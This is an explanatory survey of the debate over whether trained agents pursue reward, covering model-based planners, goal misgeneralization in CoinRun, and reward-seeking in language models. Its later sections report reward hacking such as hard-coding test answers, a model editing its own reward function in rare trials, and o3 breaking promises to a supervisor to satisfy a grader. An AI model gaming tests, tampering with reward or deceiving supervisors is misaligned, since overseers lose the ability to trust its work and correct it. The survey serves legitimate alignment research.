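AlphaZero starts with the exact rules of its game. For most tasks, nobody can write down such rules, so systems like MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero and the basis for EfficientZero, learn a model that predicts rewards and values. Deeper search then finds the best plan according to a model that may be wrong.

Looking further ahead reduces the influence of the value function, as Gwern argued, but it increases the influence of errors in the predicted rewards. In the score formula, let γ be 0.99, and suppose the value estimate at the end of a plan is off by up to 5 and each predicted reward by up to 0.1. With a plan of 10 steps, the value estimate can distort the score by up to about 4.5 and the predicted rewards by up to about 1. With 100 steps, the figures are about 1.8 and 6.3. Search also favours plans with high scores, so it tends to pick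 those whose reward the model overestimates.

Researchers who build these systems treat such errors as a serious practical problem. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an inaccurate model "can catastrophically interfere with policy learning" if the agent treats simulated experience like real experience. One remedy is for the agent to learn where its model is accurate and use it only there. *λ-AC* (2023) notes that models become harder to learn as environments grow more complex, and that their errors can affect the policy. It also finds that MuZero's training objective is biased in environments with random outcomes.

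A commenter elsewhere on LessWrong expected advanced planners to rely heavily on their value functions for a different reason. The commenter thought a learned value function could easily score a plan as abstract as an AI's vague idea for a new kind of microscope, but couldn't imagine an external reward function that could. The commenter also argued that we can't assume the value function would end up matching the reward, because the real world has too many possible actions to explore and some are irreversible.

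This is a better defence of Turner than the blueberry example because it applies to a planner that never reasons about its own training. But as in Q-learning, a wrong prediction can favour the button as easily as the trash, and more search won't correct a mistake in the model.

### Planners inside policy networks

Gwern also argued that Turner's conclusion can fail for policy gradients, the case Turner's post was written for, because REINFORCE might train a network that itself learns to plan for reward. In the discussion of *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern illustrated this with a choice between two arms, left and right, only one of which is good.

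REINFORCE first trains a simple network, which receives no input, to choose left. If the arms then swap while its weights stay fixed, the network keeps choosing left forever. Even with further training, it unlearns the habit only slowly. Gwern agreed that reward isn't this network's target. He then replaced it with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next and receives its past rewards as input. After training on a series of swaps, this network responds to a new one by choosing the wrong arm perhaps five times and then switching, with no change to its weights.

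A probability calculation can explain the number five. Suppose the good arm pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is initially a 1 in 500 chance that the arms have just swapped. Each failure is four times as likely if they have swapped as if they haven't. The probability of a swap is about 34% after four failures in a row and about 67% after five, so switching becomes the better bet at five. Gwern argued that the recurrent network has learned something equivalent to this calculation, although REINFORCE contains no model of the arms.

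This example shows that we can't infer what a trained network does from the form of the policy gradient update, but it doesn't show how often such planners appear. The recurrent network receives its rewards as input and has trained on many swaps, so it can do well only by following reward. A network without that input could follow reward only by inferring it from other signs, and might do well without doing so. Gwern himself said that there was no hard and fast distinction, and that a planning algorithm can also learn something that doesn't optimize reward. He added that a designer could replace the recurrent network with a simple rule that switches arms after enough losses. The rule would make much the same choices without any model, and Turner's definition of a reward optimizer depends only on choices.

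It is also unclear whether the recurrent network values the numbers it receives or just uses them to work out which arm gives more reward, because both would lead to the same choices in this game.

### Reward as evidence

That second possibility is the basis of a proposal in philosophy, Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). He argues that standard reinforcement learning uses reward both to update the agent's estimates and as the agent's target, and that natural agents separate these two roles. On his view, the mind aims at a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and reward signals are evidence about it, just as signals from the retina are evidence about how far away an object is.

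An agent of this kind has a reason to leave the reward button alone. Suppose it thinks pressing the button has a 90% chance of being worth 0 and a 10% chance of being worth 10, so its estimate is 1. It then presses the button and receives a reward of 10. If it treats rewards as accurate reports of value, its estimate jumps to 10. If it knows that the button sends a 10 regardless of what pressing is worth, its estimate stays at 1, because the reward was equally likely in both cases. De Font-Reaulx likens manufactured reward to an optical illusion that we can discount once we know its source.

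Temporal-difference learning can still work under this view. De Font-Reaulx notes that an agent's table of value estimates converges on the right values if the reward signal equals basic value on average. It doesn't if the signal is systematically misleading, as when basic value is healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar.

However, the temporal-difference rule has the same form whichever way we read it. A Q-learner that presses the button raises its estimate towards 10, because the rule ignores where a reward came from. EfficientZero's planning formula ignores this too. An agent that gives the button's reward less weight needs an additional model of which rewards to trust, which someone has to design or find a way to train. So de Font-Reaulx describes an agent that could plan well and not wirehead, and perhaps describes people, but his account doesn't show that today's value-based methods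 produce such an agent.

In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a commenter with a background in neuroscience gave a rival explanation for why most people say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that offers a simulated life of the most rewarding experiences. He thought that people do optimize for reward, but badly, because the picture of abandoned loved ones is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasure they could expect. If he is right, better planners should be more willing to enter the machine. De Font-Reaulx's view implies instead that an agent which understands how the machine produces its rewards has more reason to stay out.

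## What experiments and language models show

Few people in this dispute proposed an experiment that could settle it. Charlie Steiner came closest with his gridworld, where the buttons that set the reward match success at the task 99% of the time. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he predicted that a sizeable fraction of model-based agents such as EfficientZero would learn to manipulate the buttons, even if wrong settings brought very bad reward. The fraction might depend on how well the agent had learned the easy task and how different that task was from going over to the buttons. In that discussion, neither he nor Turner reported running the experiment.

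In the gridworld as Steiner described it, an agent has little to gain from touching the buttons. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, except in the 1% of episodes with a random pattern, where it is 1 half the time. An agent that always completes the task then averages 0.995, so perfect control of the buttons would add only 0.005. An agent that left the buttons alone might be indifferent to reward, or it might never have detected so small a gain. Making the pattern random in 20% of episodes would raise the gain to 0.1. Steiner's agents also differ in how they explore, plan, and use value estimates. To isolate the effect of value estimates, an experimenter would need to compare a Q-learner with a policy gradient agent that explores about as much.

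### An actor and a critic that disagree

The most relevant completed experiment is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents with PPO to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

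PPO trains both an actor and a critic, so the researchers could check what each had learned. They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, which it had learned to value. But the actor had learned to move right, and it continued through the wall all 114 times that the agent reached it.

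This confirms that a PPO actor needn't pursue the states its critic rates highly. The critic's value estimate, though trained entirely on reward, also tracked something else outside training. An agent that chose its moves by comparing this critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall and missed the 10 points elsewhere. That supports the defense of Turner's conclusion for Q-learning, because the defense requires predicted return to diverge from reward.

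The support is indirect, though, because Langosco and colleagues trained actor-critic agents rather than Q-learners. The critic estimated the return of the actor's own policy, from the states that policy visited, rather than the return of the best actions. The agents had also stopped learning by the time of the test. A Q-learner that continued to update would lower its estimate of the wall's value after getting no reward there. CoinRun also doesn't offer the choice that defines Turner's reward optimizer, because touching the coin is both the task and the source of reward.

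The agents became much better at pursuing the coin when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. Similarly, the trash robot's estimates shifted after a few rounds in which trash and reward did not coincide. But rare exceptions aren't always enough. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region near that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

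Whether exceptions help depends partly on what the network represents. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) also trained PPO agents in CoinRun, and their results suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. If so, the agent can't pursue the coin, however well it has learned to collect the reward.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments bears on Paul Christiano's objection that an agent would learn to care about the task instead of reward only if the two were perfectly aligned. Their agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Keys and reward had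 not matched perfectly in training, but collecting keys had barely reduced the agents' reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the same point about its own version of the game. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that wants only chests, while with 10 keys and 3 chests it makes long detours. So Christiano's condition is too strong for small agents like these, which can learn to pursue a proxy that closely but imperfectly matches the reward.

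*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether such outcomes can be predicted from an agent's training history. It puts trained agents in unfamiliar environments with two objects and records how often they choose each. This measures a policy's preferences without requiring anyone to inspect its value estimates, so it can't show whether a value-based agent would generalize differently. Repeating the permeable-wall test with a Q-learner would be a more direct check.

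### Critics in language-model training

Language models are the systems people now argue about most, and the objection from Q-learning reaches them only indirectly. With PPO, developers ordinarily train a critic that predicts, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how much reward the finished answer will earn. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

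A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers to a math problem are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The group average replaces the critic, so no network learns to predict reward. Many openly published reasoning models use GRPO or a variant of it, though the leading companies seldom disclose their methods. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists a base model, a reward function and a set of prompts as the three components this kind of training relies on.

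Whichever training method developers use, the finished model generates each token from its policy's probabilities. It doesn't use a value estimate unless someone adds a search procedure around it.

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, suggested in *When is reward ever the optimization target* that the critic could matter anyway. He thought a powerful critic might develop a highly general representation of whatever earns the system reward. He also guessed that the critic was probably still present in deployment. Normally it isn't, so the representation would have to pass into the policy during training to affect the finished model, which is easier if the critic and policy share layers. Herd wasn't worried, because he expected developers to have given models explicit goals long before this happened.

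GRPO closes this route, but a language model can get the concept of reward from its training text. In 2022 Turner wrote that he had not yet analyzed how starting from a pretrained language model would change his argument. In December 2025 he withdrew the part that said reward-seeking would have to develop early in training, when an agent doesn't yet have the concept of reward. Language models have that concept before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking reasoning that already occurs.

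How often that reasoning occurs at the start may matter a great deal. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* studies this kind of effect with a harmless behavior, producing a particular quotation. Some of its models were trained to produce the quotation 20% of the time before reinforcement learning began. At that rate, a group of eight samples has an 83% chance of containing the quotation at least once. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 0.8%, and an update can't reinforce the quotation if it never appears in the samples. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern in which the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it tries first. Turner's argument about exploration therefore still applies to language models, but they start with some behaviors from pretraining that they would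 otherwise have to find by exploring.

### What reward hacking shows

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, as when a coding model writes the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Gwern cited it as evidence against Turner. He argued that language models do optimize reward, because pretraining on human text teaches them to imitate people, who plan for reward. He wrote that this explains why Claude, Anthropic's model, hacks its reward, and that Turner's essay covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents.

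In his December 2025 reply, Turner distinguished two behaviors that researchers had called reward hacking since 2016: specification gaming, which is finding an unintended solution that scores well, and reward optimization, which is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He thought nearly all the reward hacking observed so far was specification gaming. He also cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to gradually lead Claude to edit its own reward function, and Claude did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

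Turner is right that we can't infer a model's motive from hard-coded test answers. If the trick earned reward during training, a policy can repeat it out of habit. Even a model that writes about wanting a high reward might be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI. That tampering is rare supports Turner's view less than he suggests, because a model could pursue high scores and still avoid tampering if it expected to be caught or had never learned that tampering increases reward.

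Olli Järviniemi, who had praised Turner's post in a review, took a position between Gwern's and Turner's. He retracted the review, then restored it with a clarification. He still thought it important that reward isn't by definition the target, but wished he had said more clearly that a model could still seek reward. He counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests as a real example of reward-seeking, while Turner calls this kind of behavior specification gaming, so much of their disagreement is about the label. Gwern and Turner disagree about what the model would do if its usual behavior no longer earned a high score, which an experiment could settle.

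| What drives the model | Hard-codes test answers | Changes its behavior when it learns that the grader rewards something else | Overwrites the recorded reward if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit that earned reward | Yes | No | Only if training reinforced it |
| The grader's approval | Yes, if the grader accepts them | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The reward signal itself | Yes, if they score well | Yes | Yes |

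Redwood Research proposes a version of the last test, called an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its current reward should accept, even if it expected the developers to shelve it afterwards. But the model may not believe the offer.

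Turner said he would change his mind if a system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations telling it to maximize reward, met two conditions. Across varied tasks, when it could either do the task or get more reward but not both, it would have to choose the reward over 70% of the time. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it. The second condition makes this test stricter than his 2022 definition. A model that abandoned its task whenever something else earned more reward, but never tried to influence the reward signal, could meet the definition without refuting his prediction.

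### Tests that change what the grader rewards

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran something close to the test in the table's middle column. They trained models on contrasting sets of synthetic documents about what the grader rewards, then compared the models' behavior. In one environment, a model must either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete the task. A late checkpoint of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty. It often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. Across the experiments, models tended to side with the grader more as reinforcement learning progressed.

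Neither a fixed habit of finishing tasks nor a fixed habit of honesty can explain this difference, which is the best evidence so far for Gwern's side of the argument about language models. In the honesty condition, the model gave up the task 91% of the time, apparently because it predicted that the grader would prefer that. By Turner's 2022 definition, this looks a lot like choosing reward over the task, at least if we count only the assigned job as the task. It doesn't meet his 2025 conditions, because the model did what it predicted the grader would prefer and did not tamper with the grading mechanism.

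Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that had been trained to reward-hack. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. Specification gaming and concern for the grader may be different things, as Turner says, but here training a model in the first greatly increased the second. These tests measure how a language model's policy behaves after its beliefs about the grader change, and they don't show whether a critic helped to produce the effect.

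In March 2026, the LessWrong post *Physics of RL* offered a mathematical account of why reward-seeking might grow during training. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward, with probability p, and those that don't. Expected reward is then

E = p · S + (1 − p) · L

where S is the average reward of the reward-seeking attempts and L that of the others. The post writes p as a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. The slope of expected reward with respect to that number is p(1 − p)(S − L). With S = 0.8 and L = 0.5, the slope is about 0.0003 when p is 0.1% and 0.075 when p is 50%, so rare reward-seeking grows very slowly at first. Meanwhile, nearly all the model's practice goes into improving L. If L catches up with S in time, the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears.

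Training on many tasks can help reward-seeking outpace skills specific to one task. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and reasoning about reward on one makes it more likely on each of the others at half strength. If these effects add up, as the post assumes, the total effect on each task is 50.5 times that of training on that task alone. Task-specific skills get little or no such help. In the post's simulations, a wider range of tasks could therefore offset a lower initial probability of reward-seeking. Turner had already written in 2022 that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-based thinking across many tasks at once, but that it would select just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

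In CoinRun, by contrast, the agents learned to pursue the coin when their training was more varied. The two results are compatible because moving the coin around makes the end wall a less reliable guide to reward, while the coin still always predicts it. Across math problems, coding tasks and conversations, no single object always comes with reward, so a model that can work out what its grader rewards can get more reward by doing so.

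*Physics of RL* trained no agents, and its equations contain no critic. It also assumes that a model can reach a perfect score with or without thinking about reward, and that improving at one approach doesn't help with the other. One commenter objected that the equations leave out how much training a skill takes, and that reward-seeking might not be worth that training if it depends on the same local skills anyway. The post proposes testing its assumptions by fine-tuning language models to reason about reward more often, then training them on one task at a time and on several together. Running those experiments with both PPO and GRPO would also test Herd's suggestion about the critic.
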